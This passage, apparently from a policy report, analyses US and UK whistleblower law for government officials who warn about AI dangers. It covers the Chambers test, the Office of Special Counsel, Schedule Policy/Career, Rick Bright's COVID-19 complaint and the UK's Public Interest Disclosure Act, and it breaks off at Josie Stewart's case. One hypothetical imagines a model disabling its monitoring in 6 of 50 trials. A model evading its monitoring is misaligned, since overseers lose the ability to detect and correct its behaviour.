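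The law does not protect communications about "policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority", such as a choice to fund one program instead of another, unless the employee reasonably believes that the communication reveals one of the listed wrongs. Suppose an agency lawfully decides to let AI run water plants. An official who writes that the decision is unwise has no protection, but one who writes that the software due to start dosing chlorine in June failed its safety test may well have it.

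### The Chambers test

The leading case on disclosures of danger concerned the budget and staffing of the US Park Police. In November 2003 Teresa Chambers, the force's chief, told a *Washington Post* reporter that it had too few officers. She said accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. The Interior Department put her on leave three days after the article appeared and fired her the following July.

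The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) at first called this a policy disagreement, which it would protect only if no reasonable person could defend the policy. The Federal Circuit disagreed. Prost (2008), in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, explained that this demanding standard belongs to claims of gross mismanagement. Every police budget leaves some risks uncovered, but an employee who describes the consequences of a budget decision may still be disclosing a danger. Prost set out three factors for judging whether the danger is substantial and specific:

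- **Likelihood.** The law should not protect a warning about harm that could happen only under "speculative or improbable conditions".
- **Timing.** Harm in the immediate or near future counts for much more than harm in the distant future.
- **Nature of the harm.** The tribunal considers how bad the consequences could be.

Prost also quoted two examples from the 1978 Senate report on the original law. An allegation by an engineer at the nuclear regulator that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate would qualify for protection, but a general complaint by an Environmental Protection Agency employee that the agency does too little for the environment would not.

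When the case returned to the court two years later, *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (Dyk, 2010) held that the law protected the statement about the parkway, because Chambers had identified the harm and its cause, and the accidents had already happened. The law did not protect her remark that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year, because a budget figure alone does not show a danger. In January 2011, after she had been out of the job for more than six years, the board ordered the department to reinstate her within 20 days and compensate her, according to JURIST's *Employee protection board orders reinstatement of US Park Police chief* (2011).

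### Two warnings about AI

Suppose an agency plans to let an AI system control chlorine levels at 40 water plants starting in June. An evaluator simulates 200 sensor failures, and in 18 of them the system releases an unsafe dose. Together the plants have about five such failures a month, so the evaluator can expect an unsafe dose roughly every two months unless an operator steps in. The evaluator discloses this, naming the system, the cause, the date and the people at risk. The disclosure resembles the reactor engineer's warning in the Senate report, and a tribunal would probably protect it.

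Misuse is harder to fit into the test. In the previous section's example, the evaluator's rerun showed that a model could solve 14 of 40 dangerous virology problems. For that capability to cause harm, someone must want to cause it, get the model and have the necessary laboratory skills, and the agency's lawyers would call that speculative. A 1992 MSPB decision that Dyk cited could help the evaluator. It protected a body armor designer who warned that real mines were much more powerful than those the armor had to withstand. The harm depended on a soldier encountering a mine, but the mines existed. The evaluator should likewise show that the threat is real, with evidence such as a release date, a safeguard that failed in testing, or records of users who have already tried to get this kind of help.

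Suppose an official tells an inspector general that the government is recklessly racing China to build stronger AI, and that humanity could lose control of it. Encouraging faster development is a lawful use of discretion, so the official must rely on the exception for danger. Disagreement among experts doesn't defeat the claim, because the tribunal decides only whether a disinterested observer *could* see a danger. The problem is that the official cannot identify which system will cause the disaster, or say when or how it will happen.

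The statute requires a danger to be both substantial and specific. Under Chambers, the size of the harm helps to show that a danger is substantial, while its likelihood and timing help to show that it is specific. The official might reply that even a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone is worse than any number of traffic accidents. That is a serious argument about policy, but it does not satisfy the statute. Calling the race gross mismanagement would probably fail too, because reasonable people debate it.

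The closest precedent involves Vaughn Standley, an Energy Department engineer who worked on satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions. In 2014 Standley told his supervisor that the government needed a new version of one sensor, and the supervisor considered cutting its funding. Standley later failed to win a promotion and alleged retaliation. He argued that the country might lose its ability to detect nuclear detonations, which would endanger the public and breach a statute requiring the government to maintain that ability.

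Standley lost without a hearing on the merits. In *Standley v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2017), the Federal Circuit called the matter a policy dispute. The statute put the duty on the defense secretary and did not require any particular sensor. The board had found that Standley described only a possible harm "at an undefined point in the future", without saying how large or likely it was, and he did not contest this on appeal. The decision does not bind later courts, and Standley had no lawyer. Still, if the danger of failing to detect nuclear explosions was too vague, a general warning about racing toward advanced AI probably would be too.

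An official with that general fear should look for a specific fact behind it. A record showing that a particular model disabled its monitoring in 6 of 50 trials, and that the agency will connect the model to a live network on March 1, is a much better disclosure than an essay about the race.

### Reporting the danger

Employees can make a disclosure to their agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog with its own investigators, or to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), which is outside the agency. In 2020, Rick Bright, a federal vaccine official, filed a complaint with the OSC about COVID-19 preparedness.

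The OSC has 45 days to decide whether there is a substantial likelihood that the disclosure reveals wrongdoing or danger. If it decides there is, it directs the head of the agency to investigate and report back, normally within 60 days. The employee can comment on the report, and the OSC then sends it to the president and Congress with its own view of whether the findings are reasonable. The OSC cannot order the agency to change course or to delay a deployment in the meantime.

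Because the agency investigates itself, an evaluator should consider who would write the report. The head of the Commerce Department would oversee an inquiry into one of the department's own AI decisions. An inspector general is more independent of the managers involved and can demand documents directly, but can only recommend a remedy. The OSC keeps the employee's name confidential unless it decides it must reveal the name because of an imminent danger or crime, and an AI emergency could qualify.

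The government investigates few disclosures this way. The Law Office of Justin Schnitzer's *Federal Whistleblower Oversight Has Functionally Collapsed, New 14-Year Data Analysis Reveals* (2026) calculates from OSC data that the agency referred 27 of the 2,535 disclosures it received in fiscal year 2025, or about 1 percent, and that the referral rate has fallen 88 percent since 2018. The firm published these figures in a press release criticizing federal oversight, and some disclosures belong elsewhere or lack evidence. The Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Delivers Exceptional Performance in Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), by contrast, ranks the year among the most productive in the agency's history. The OSC sent the president and Congress 49 reports on disclosures, up from 43, according to FedManager's *Hatch Act Cases Against Former Feds Resume*. In one case, mine safety employees revealed that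 their agency had listed working mines in US Pacific territories as abandoned, which let it avoid mandatory inspections.

Both accounts can be accurate, because a report published in 2025 may come from a referral made years earlier. The referral rate is more useful to an evaluator deciding what to do. It suggests sending the OSC a short, well-documented disclosure and not relying on the OSC alone.

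### Challenging retaliation

If a manager punishes an employee for a disclosure, the employee can file a separate complaint with the OSC. The forbidden punishments, which include ordering a psychiatric examination, are the same as those for refusing an unlawful order. The OSC can investigate, negotiate a settlement, or ask the MSPB to halt the punishment temporarily. If the OSC closes the case or has not acted after 120 days, the employee can take the case to the MSPB without it. An employee facing dismissal can usually appeal to the MSPB directly. An administrative judge hears the case, and the board reviews the judge's decision. The loser can then appeal to the Federal Circuit or, in most whistleblower cases, a regional appeals court.

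The employee must prove that it is more likely than not (a "preponderance of the evidence") that the disclosure qualified for protection and that it contributed to the punishment. The employee can often prove the second point by showing that the manager knew about the disclosure and acted soon afterwards.

The agency must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the disclosure. The tribunal weighs the strength of the agency's reasons, the managers' motive to retaliate, and how the agency treated similar employees who were not whistleblowers. The official who fired Chambers testified that three charges together justified firing her. One of them depended on the protected statement about the parkway. Without those three, he said, he would probably have proposed a suspension and perhaps a job with less responsibility.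 Dyk sent the case back partly because this testimony left it unclear whether the official would have fired her anyway.

An employee who wins can get the job back, along with lost pay, legal fees and compensation for other losses. But advocates counted only three wins for whistleblowers in more than 200 Federal Circuit decisions between 1994 and 2012, when Congress strengthened the law, partly in response. The burdens of proof now favor employees more than that record suggests, but as Standley found, the agency doesn't have to prove anything unless the disclosure qualifies for protection.

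The OSC received more than 6,570 complaints about prohibited personnel practices in fiscal year 2025, a record and almost 2,400 more than the year before, according to FedManager. That total includes complaints about discrimination and other abuses as well as retaliation, and the government was dismissing staff on a large scale that year.

### Classified information and intelligence staff

Protection for a disclosure that contains secrets depends on who receives it.

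| Recipient | Unclassified information | Classified information |
|---|---|---|
| OSC, inspector general or another official whom the agency has designated | Protected | Protected, through secure channels |
| Congress | Protected | Protected only if the head of a non-intelligence agency classified it and it does not reveal intelligence sources or methods |
| Press or public | Protected unless a statute specifically forbids disclosure | Not protected |

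An AI evaluator could lose protection under these rules without realizing it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) controls the classified assessments of advanced models' cyber capabilities. Because the NSA is an intelligence agency, this part of the law would not protect an evaluator who sent one of those assessments to a congressional committee. Taking it to an inspector general would be safer. Companies' confidential data also requires care, because a criminal statute bars officials from revealing trade secrets without authority, and a court might treat that statute as a specific ban on publishing them.

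The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) also has a limited role when a disclosure contains secret foreign intelligence. It must pass the disclosure to the congressional intelligence committees and to the president's national security adviser, who may well have helped make the policy in question. The OSC can then take no further action.

Staff of the CIA, the NSA and several other intelligence agencies have separate rules. They can report an "urgent concern" to their inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. Differences of opinion about public policy do not count as urgent concerns. Another statute forbids retaliation for protected disclosures, including disclosures of substantial and specific dangers, but the employee cannot appeal to the MSPB or, in most cases, to a court. The last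 resort is a panel of three inspectors general, which can only make recommendations. The FBI has its own system, which since 2022 has included a right of appeal to the MSPB.

Losing a security clearance can end a career in any agency that tests AI for military or intelligence uses. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) cannot review whether an agency had good reason to revoke a clearance. The law forbids agencies to revoke a clearance as retaliation, but an employee who suspects retaliation has to appeal within the executive branch.

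### Upheaval at the watchdogs

In February 2025 President Trump fired Hampton Dellinger, the head of the Office of Special Counsel (OSC). The law allowed a president to remove him only for misconduct or poor performance. Dellinger sued but dropped the case after an appeals court let the removal take effect. Trump temporarily gave the job to Doug Collins, the secretary of veterans affairs. The Project On Government Oversight's *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks* called this an inherent conflict of interest, because Collins's department generates more complaints to the OSC than any other. The next acting head, Jamieson Greer, was also the US trade representative, and a deputy signed the OSC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* for him.

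Trump also fired Cathy Harris, a Democratic member of the MSPB. For about six months the board lacked the two members it needs to decide appeals. Administrative judges kept hearing cases, but whistleblowers and agencies that lost had to wait for the board to rule on any appeal. The board regained its quorum when James Woodruff II joined in October 2025, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

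The administration argues that people who exercise executive power must answer to the president. Critics reply that an office that protects employees from the administration cannot do its job if the administration can fire its head at will. PEER, a group that represents public employees on environmental issues, points out in *Agencies for Protecting Whistleblowers are Decapitated and Downsizing* that Trump also removed inspectors general while disclosures were increasing. They rose from 906 in 2012 to 1,757 in 2024. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed a group of nominees to oversight and workforce posts. Newhouse (2026) reported in *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate* that several will lead agencies the administration has cut or otherwise weakened.

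### Schedule Policy/Career

The Whistleblower Protection Act no longer covers some officials. It has always excluded jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". Presidents used that phrase mainly for political appointees, but the Schedule Policy/Career rule, which took effect on March 9, 2026, applies it to career staff. On June 3 Trump signed an order that moved about 8,000 employees into the new category.

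*Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) counts more than 4,800 types of position in the order's 229-page appendix. About 97 percent were at or above GS-15, the top grade of the general pay scale. Most of the titles suggested managers, budget staff or policy analysts, but some epidemiologists and physicians at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also lost protection. The administration first estimated that it would move 50,000 employees, and Bednar expects more transfers.

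The appendix to the Federal Register's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026) lists policy advisers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent body of the government's AI testing center. It does not list the institute's ordinary scientists, so most of the center's evaluators probably keep their protection under the Act. It also lists export policy analysts at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses sales of advanced AI chips. If one of these analysts warned that a sale was dangerous, they could lose their job without a right to appeal to the MSPB.

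Agencies must still prohibit retaliation against these employees, but they enforce the ban themselves. Under the Office of Personnel Management's *Policy Template* of February 2026, an employee has 15 business days to complain to the agency's lawyers. An official whom the general counsel considers unbiased decides the case within 60 days, and nobody outside the agency reviews the decision. An analyst who accuses a department's leaders of retaliation is therefore likely to have the case decided by someone who works for them. The office revised the template in June, and agencies can adapt it.

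The administration defends the rule as a way to hold federal employees accountable. Trump wrote in the June order that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors thought they could remove an employee for serious misconduct, and only a quarter thought they could remove a seriously poor performer. The Office of Personnel Management argued in its 2025 proposal that many career staff use their positions to advance their own preferences over the elected president's agenda, which the duty to implement is meant to prevent. The office also says in *OPM Finalizes Schedule Policy/Career Rule to Strengthen Accountability* that the rule bans loyalty tests and political discrimination.

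Critics think that officials who can lose their jobs without explanation will stop giving unwelcome advice. The Washington Examiner's *Unions condemn Trump order making federal workers 'at-will' employees* (2026) reports that the largest federal union accused the administration of removing protection against political retaliation. Bednar adds that taking tenure without notice or a hearing from people who already have it may violate the Constitution. Bednar also notes that 94 percent of more than 40,000 public comments opposed the rule. A ban on loyalty tests does little for dismissed employees who have no independent tribunal where they can prove they were subjected to one.

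Another rule, from July 2026, covers "suitability", meaning whether a person's character and conduct make them fit for federal work. It lets the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) direct agencies to remove employees for things they did after being hired. Employees appeal these removals to OPM instead of the MSPB. OPM had argued that removing an employee should be no harder than rejecting an applicant for the same conduct. Its 2025 draft listed refusing to certify compliance with nondisclosure obligations as a ground for removal, so an official in a dispute over confidential AI results has reason to check the final grounds closely.

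### The courts and the president's power to fire

Several unions and advocacy groups have sued over Schedule Policy/Career. One of their main arguments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), is that Congress let presidents make only "necessary" exceptions to the normal civil service rules, and that courts can decide whether an exception is necessary. The government replies that the law gives the president broad authority over the civil service. Most of these cases were stalled until Trump named the affected positions in June.

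The administration has also fired employees outside the new category, relying directly on Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power. If that argument succeeds, a president could fire almost any official for making a disclosure, regardless of the Whistleblower Protection Act.

So far the administration has lost at least one important case. On October 26, 2026, Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the Justice Department had illegally fired Maurene Comey, a career prosecutor and the daughter of former FBI director James Comey. He ordered the department to reinstate her with back pay, and the department appealed (Lorrain (2026), *Judge Rules Against Politicalization of DOJ’s Workforce*). In December another judge let a dismissed immigration judge's challenge proceed (Wagner (2026), *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*).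 In June the full Federal Circuit agreed to hear a similar case, a step appeals courts reserve for their most important disputes (Wagner (2026), *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). Of these cases, this one will matter most to whistleblowers, because the Federal Circuit hears many of the appeals from the MSPB.

### AI whistleblower laws

New laws and bills on AI whistleblowing cover company staff. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of the largest AI developers who work on catastrophic risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect employees and contractors across the industry who report security flaws or lawbreaking. Neither gives federal officials any new protection. A separate federal law protects employees of government contractors, including the contractors that run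 most of the national laboratories, when they report substantial and specific dangers related to a contract.

Laws that protect company whistleblowers could still bring information to officials. Under SB 53, a developer's employee may report a catastrophic risk to a federal authority, and the recipient could be an evaluator at the government's testing center. If the information meets the Chambers test, the evaluator can pass it to an inspector general as a protected disclosure, because the Whistleblower Protection Act also covers information that someone else has already disclosed.

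## Rick Bright's 2020 complaint about COVID-19 preparedness

Rick Bright's case is the closest American precedent for an official who warns of a catastrophe that leaders are discounting. In early 2020 Bright ran the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). BARDA pays companies to turn promising drugs, vaccines and tests into approved products for use in an epidemic or a biological attack. Bright, an immunologist, joined it in 2010 and became director in November 2016. He was a career official, not a political appointee, as Axios reported in *Head of vaccine agency says he was ousted for resisting hydroxychloroquine* (2020). His boss was Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary for preparedness and response, who answered to the health secretary, Alex Azar.

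The complaint that Bright's lawyers sent to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) in May 2020 is the fullest account of what happened. The website The Internet Patrol published the text. The complaint quotes dozens of emails and attaches them as exhibits, so what officials wrote is well documented, but the evidence for what they said in meetings is mostly Bright's word.

### The warnings about supplies

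On January 18, 2020, Bright asked Kadlec to convene the department's senior disaster group. Kadlec replied that he was not sure this was "a time sensitive urgency". The group met on January 23, after the first confirmed American case. That day Bright told Azar that BARDA needed virus samples and money, and that the virus might already be spreading in the United States. According to the complaint, Azar and Kadlec expected to keep the virus out, and Kadlec's chief of staff later told Bright that the request for money had offended the department's leaders.

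Bright was also hearing from Mike Bowen, part-owner of a Texas mask manufacturer. Bowen wrote on January 22 that the company had four idle production lines for N95 masks, which filter out airborne particles, and could restart them with government help. Bright forwarded Bowen's warnings to Kadlec and to the officials responsible for supplies.

HHS answered the complaint point by point in HHS's *Claim vs. Reality* (2020).

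| Supply | Bright's warning | What the complaint's documents show | HHS's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus samples | January 13: developers need them urgently | A colleague wrote on January 27 that nobody had officially asked China for samples | HHS had tried several channels, some of them secret from Bright, and China refused |
| N95 masks | January 25: supplies are running very low | Supply staff wrote in late January that there was cause for concern "but not panic" | BARDA did not buy masks, and stockpile staff had replied to Bowen in January |
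| Needles and syringes | March 12: making enough to vaccinate the country could take over two years | A stockpile official agreed but foresaw trouble finding the money | Other staff had raised this earlier, and Kadlec had already set up a task force |

The mask warning has the best support. At a meeting on February 7, Bright and a colleague from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cited earlier studies estimating that a pandemic could require up to 3.5 billion N95 masks. On February 25, Azar told the Senate that the national stockpile held 30 million, which is less than 1 percent of that estimate. Hospitals surveyed by the department's inspector general about their experience in late March reported widespread shortages of protective equipment, a finding that House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats later cited.

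HHS was right that Bright had no authority over masks and could not see everything his superiors were doing, but that does not answer the charge that they acted too slowly. HHS had a better reply to the claim that leaders excluded BARDA from meetings as punishment. It quoted an email from Bright's exhibits in which he called BARDA an "obvious group to cut" from a smaller meeting because of its rank.

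### Going to the White House

Bright made more progress outside the department. Bowen had put him in touch with Peter Navarro, President Trump's trade adviser, and the two met at the White House on February 8. The next day Bright helped Navarro write a memorandum urging the government to halt exports of N95 masks, buy the available supply of the antiviral drug remdesivir and start a crash vaccine program. On February 10 a National Security Council committee told HHS to carry out these recommendations, and Kadlec announced them to his staff as priorities.

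The supply of masks changed much more slowly. Four days after Kadlec's announcement, his supply staff wrote in slides that they knew of no immediate problems. The department did not ask manufacturers what they could sell until February 26, and the government did not restrict exports until April.

Bright's warning about testing swabs produced a quicker result. On March 12 he learned that a main supplier was in Lombardy, the locked-down center of Italy's outbreak. BARDA arranged for military aircraft to collect the swabs if the defense secretary approved. By Bright's account, Kadlec refused to discuss the plan. Bright emailed Navarro's office on March 14 and had approval within hours. According to the complaint, 25 million swabs had been delivered by early May. Navarro needed only one official's approval to get the swabs, whereas more masks required contracts, money and factories.

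Bright also briefed members of Congress, who gave BARDA $3.5 billion directly in the relief act of March 27. The complaint presents the funding as his achievement. He may have helped, but Congress was spending about $2 trillion in the same act and would probably have funded vaccine development anyway.

Bright faced repercussions for going around Kadlec. The complaint describes colleagues' remarks about "Rick's friend in the White House", and Kadlec's chief of staff told Bright not to contact congressional offices again for the time being.

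### The dispute over chloroquine

A dispute over chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, two related malaria drugs, ended Bright's time at BARDA. On March 17 the drug company Bayer offered the government three million chloroquine tablets. An official in Kadlec's office called the offer a potential "BIG immediate win". BARDA's scientists replied the same day that no data showed the drug helped COVID-19 patients and that it carried safety risks. Two days later Trump promised to make the drugs available almost immediately.

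On March 23 the department's top lawyer told Bright that Azar wanted BARDA to set up, within two days, a nationwide program that would let patients take chloroquine at home and enter their symptoms in an app instead of seeing a doctor. Bright and Janet Woodcock, a senior official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), pressed for a narrower emergency authorization that covered only hospital patients. They succeeded, and the FDA issued the narrower authorization on March 29.

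Bright had changed the policy while still carrying it out, but the compromise required him to sign the request for the authorization. He edited the letter to make clear that his superiors had directed him to sign it. HHS still used the request later to argue that he had sponsored the drug. The department also said that he had sought a donation of hydroxychloroquine from another company and praised his staff for acquiring supplies. Bright told Congress that he had supported testing the drug in controlled trials and objected to its use without a doctor's supervision. Those two positions are consistent, though the record is more complicated than his first public statements suggested.

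The restriction did not last long. On April 4 Brett Giroir, the assistant secretary for health, relayed a White House order to "flood" New York and New Jersey with hydroxychloroquine. A stockpile official pointed out that the authorization covered only hospital patients. Giroir answered that pharmacies needed the drug too, and doctors could already prescribe it because the FDA had approved it for other diseases.

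Bright then gave a journalist internal emails about the drugs' risks and about the factories in India and Pakistan, which the FDA had not inspected. The emails were not classified, and Bright argued in his complaint that the law protected this disclosure. He also said he had exhausted every way of alerting the government. HHS pointed out that he had acknowledged on the complaint form that he had not taken his concerns to the inspector general. The law did not require him to, but the omission made his claim easier for the department to dispute.

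In early June, a large British trial found that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths among hospital patients. The FDA revoked the authorization on June 15 at the request of BARDA, which by then had a new director.

### Removal and the OSC's finding

On April 20 Kadlec texted Bright to tell him he was moving to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research agency. HHS first described the move as part of a "bold plan" to speed up testing. After Bright publicly called it retaliation, officials told reporters that he had managed BARDA badly and mistreated staff. They also accused him of awarding a $456 million vaccine contract to Johnson & Johnson on his own authority.

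In the complaint, Bright answers the contract charge by saying that BARDA's experts recommended the award and that Kadlec approved it the day he received the request. On management, he cites Kadlec's own September 2019 review, which gave him the top mark in every category except "Leading People", where he got the second-highest. Some colleagues may still have had good reason to dislike working for him. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Rick Bright, Head of BARDA, Abruptly Out; Files 82 Page Complaint* (2020) noted that newspapers were quoting some HHS insiders who called him a top-notch leader and others who thought the department should have fired him long before. But HHS would have found the transfer easier to defend if it had documented these problems. According to a press report cited in the complaint, HHS officials also said that the leak was the last straw.

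Bright filed the complaint on May 5. Two days later the OSC told his lawyers it had made a preliminary finding of "reasonable grounds" to believe HHS had retaliated. It asked HHS to put Bright back in charge of BARDA for 45 days while the OSC investigated.

HHS did not temporarily reinstate Bright. His *Second Addendum to the Complaint of Prohibited Personnel Practice* reported that the department had not replied after 49 days. No one could enforce the watchdog's finding in his favor. The Merit Systems Protection Board could not order his temporary return because it had no members, as the Senate had not confirmed any of Trump's nominees.

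Bright, who had overseen more than 200 projects and a staff of over 250, had one part-time assistant at NIH and a target of five to eight projects. He worked only on scaling up existing tests and had no part in vaccines, his specialty. The addendum also alleges that Azar told staff not to help Bright succeed. Bright heard this from a BARDA employee, who had heard it from the new director, so the account is weak evidence on its own.

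### Testimony and settlement

Bright testified to a House health subcommittee on May 14. In his written statement, *Scientific Integrity in the COVID-19 Response* (2020), he called for a national testing strategy and more production of equipment, and predicted the "darkest winter in modern history" if the government did not plan better. January 2021 was the deadliest month of the American epidemic up to that point.

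The hearing put Bright's account on the public record but did little to test it. The committee's chair said Azar, Kadlec and Navarro had declined to appear (Rev, *Dr. Rick Bright Testimony Transcript*). Michael Burgess, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said Bright's allegations deserved investigation but that a hearing nine days after the filing was premature. In a letter to the OSC, Jordan (2020), the senior Republican on the House oversight committee, complained that Bright had been too ill to start at NIH but well enough to testify for hours. Bright replied that he had taken approved sick leave for high blood pressure and was on vacation leave the day of the hearing.

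Trump called Bright "a disgruntled employee". Azar compared him to a choir member who now claimed to have been a soloist, meaning that everyone in the administration had been saying the same things. Navarro, Bright's former ally, also attacked him. Good Morning America reported that Trump kept praising hydroxychloroquine to reporters, apparently on the day of the hearing. There is no sign that the testimony changed drug policy or the supply of masks.

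Bright resigned from NIH in October 2020 and then advised President-elect Biden's transition team on COVID-19, according to The Hill's *Whistleblower scientist settles complaint over Trump COVID-19 response*. HHS settled with him in August 2021, 15 months after he filed his complaint. The parties did not publish the terms, but Whistleblowers Blog, citing the New York Times, reported that the settlement included back pay, the cost of private security and temporary housing after threats, and damages for distress.

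The settlement does not prove that HHS retaliated. The Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Announces Settlement Agreement Between HHS and Former BARDA Director* (2021) describes the office's investigation but announces no final finding. By then, HHS was also part of an administration that Bright had advised. No tribunal decided whether the law protected his warnings or his contact with the journalist.

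A later Government Accountability Office report gave some support to Bright's broader complaint. In it, staff at two health agencies described what they saw as political interference in pandemic science. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives discussed the report at a hearing in April 2022. The report did not examine whether Kadlec removed Bright for speaking up.

### Applying the case to AI

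Bright's best warning compared the number of masks the country would need with the number it had. Anyone with access to the stockpile's records could check it, however likely they thought a pandemic was. An official worried about AI can look for similar gaps in preparedness. For example, the official might find that a government plan assumes 40 specialists could respond to an AI-assisted attack on hospitals, but the agency employs six. A minister or secretary who thinks such an attack unlikely can still see that the plan would fail.

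The complaint was less disciplined, combining the supply warnings with three years of disputes over contracts, a friend of Kadlec's who developed drugs, and a consultant's influence on the department. Some of that history helped show a motive for retaliation, but it also gave HHS many more claims to contest, and scientific judgments about unproven drugs are easier to contest than an inventory. In 2019 Bright had refused to fund the experimental antiviral molnupiravir without human safety data. The drug later passed its trials and won emergency authorization. That doesn't show he was wrong to ask for the data, but such disputes can look different afterwards. An AI official would do better to report the urgent danger in a short disclosure and put complaints about favoritism toward a developer in a separate one.

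The official should also expect to lose the job before receiving any protection. The OSC acted within two days, about as fast as a watchdog agency can, but Bright never returned to BARDA. Anyone whose knowledge is essential to managing a danger should brief a deputy and leave the evidence in official files before making a disclosure that may get them removed.

Other parts of the case would be hard for an AI evaluator to repeat. Bright ran an agency and senators called him directly, neither of which is true of a typical evaluator. Because his emails were unclassified, he could show them to a reporter and attach them to a complaint. An evaluator often could not do this with secret or proprietary test results.

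Bright was also asking the government to buy supplies, and if he had been wrong, it would have had a surplus of masks. An official who wants to delay an AI model is asking leaders to give up something they value, perhaps a lead over China, so they will demand stronger evidence, which may not come in time. Bright could point to past pandemics, and hospitals were reporting shortages within about two months of his first warnings. A warning about losing control of an AI system has no such history behind it, and the first clear confirmation might come only when the disaster happens.

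## Whistleblowing law for UK civil servants

Britain has no counterpart to the Office of Special Counsel, which made a preliminary finding for Bright within two days. A British official whose department punishes them for giving a warning has to bring a claim in an employment tribunal under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added its protections to the Employment Rights Act 1996. The 1998 Act covers workers in England, Wales and Scotland, including most civil servants.

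### What counts as a qualifying disclosure

The worker must disclose information, not just an opinion. They must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show at least one of these:

- a crime;
- a breach of a legal obligation;
- a miscarriage of justice;
- a danger to someone's health or safety;
- damage to the environment;
- deliberate concealment of any of the above.

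In April 2026 the government added sexual harassment to the kinds of wrongdoing covered by whistleblowing law, according to its *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers factsheet*. A disclosure can concern past, present or likely future wrongdoing or danger, and it still qualifies if the whistleblower's belief was reasonable but turns out to be mistaken.

The American law also covers gross mismanagement and gross waste, which the British list leaves out. But British law does not require a danger to be "substantial and specific", as American law does. That requirement would probably leave a general warning about an AI race unprotected in the United States.

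The word "likely" in the Act could be a problem for an official worried about AI. In a 2003 case about a breach of a legal obligation, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read it as "more probable than not". On that reading, an official who puts the chance of an AI disaster at 1 in 100 seems to fail the test. The official could reply that the Act's test is whether people are likely to be *endangered*, not hurt. Someone working under a cracked crane is in danger even if the crane will probably hold today. A tribunal might accept this argument for a known fault in a particular system, but it would be harder to win for a disaster that experts cannot agree is possible.

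### Who the official can tell

The conditions get stricter the further the information travels from the employer.

| Recipient | Section | What the law requires besides a qualifying disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 43C | Nothing more |
| Legal adviser | 43D | The worker is seeking legal advice |
| Minister | 43E | A minister appointed the worker's employer under a statute, as with some public bodies |
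| Prescribed person, usually a regulator on a government list | 43F | The worker reasonably believes that the matter is within that body's remit and that the information is substantially true |
| Anyone else, including the press | 43G | The worker reasonably believes the information is substantially true, is not acting for personal gain, and meets one of three further conditions; going outside must also be reasonable |
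| Anyone else, if the failure is exceptionally serious | 43H | As for 43G, but without the three further conditions |

A worker needs to meet only one of the three further conditions in section 43G. The first is that the worker reasonably expects to be punished for telling the employer or a prescribed person. The second is that there is no prescribed person and the worker reasonably believes that the employer would hide or destroy the evidence. The third is that the worker has already told the employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing. In judging whether the disclosure was reasonable, a tribunal considers who received it, how serious the failure was, what the employer did about earlier warnings and whether the worker broke a duty of confidence to someone else.

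The law does not define "exceptionally serious". The government's guidance, *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, leaves tribunals to decide case by case. A credible risk of mass deaths should meet the standard, but an official would learn whether a tribunal agreed only after speaking out.

An official who reports a concern to a nominated officer under the Civil Service Code is still telling the employer, so the least demanding conditions for whistleblower protection apply. A short email to a manager that states the facts and the danger is therefore the safest way to gain that protection.

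### No prescribed person for AI

No prescribed person appears to cover AI safety as a whole. The list includes the Information Commissioner, the Health and Safety Executive and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (govukdiff, 2025). Each can receive concerns about AI only within its own remit, such as misuse of personal data or a hazard at a nuclear site. The head of the National Audit Office, who is listed for the proper conduct of public business and value for money, might suit an official who thinks a department is buying an unsafe system.

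These bodies already receive many reports. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Whistleblowing a timely reminder for regulated businesses* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office received 252 disclosures in 2023–24 and that Ofcom, the communications regulator, received 54 in 2024–25. But National Law Review reports that prescribed persons tend to treat disclosures as intelligence about a sector rather than as individual cases to resolve. An evaluator could therefore make a protected report about one AI system and never learn whether anyone acted on it.

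### Who has no protection

The law excludes members of the armed forces and staff of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The exclusion covers some government work on AI, because the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises on AI-assisted cyberattacks, is part of GCHQ. If an analyst at the Centre and an evaluator at the AI Security Institute reported the same dangerous result to their managers, only the evaluator could bring a claim under the Act.

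A disclosure also loses protection if making it is a crime. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes some disclosures criminal, so an official who gives a newspaper secret intelligence about an AI-assisted weapon may have no employment claim, however serious the danger it reveals.

The law also does not protect job applicants outside the National Health Service, as the whistleblowing charity Protect explains in its account of a Court of Appeal ruling. An AI company could reject a former official for having blown the whistle, and the official could not use this law to challenge the decision.

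### Josie Stewart and the evacuation of Kabul

Few civil servants have tested the law on disclosures to the press, and the leading case is Josie Stewart's. Stewart had spent seven years at the Department for International Development and its successor, the FCDO. According to the Law Gazette, she was working at the British embassy in Kabul when the Taliban took the city in August 2021, and she volunteered for the FCDO's Afghan crisis center.

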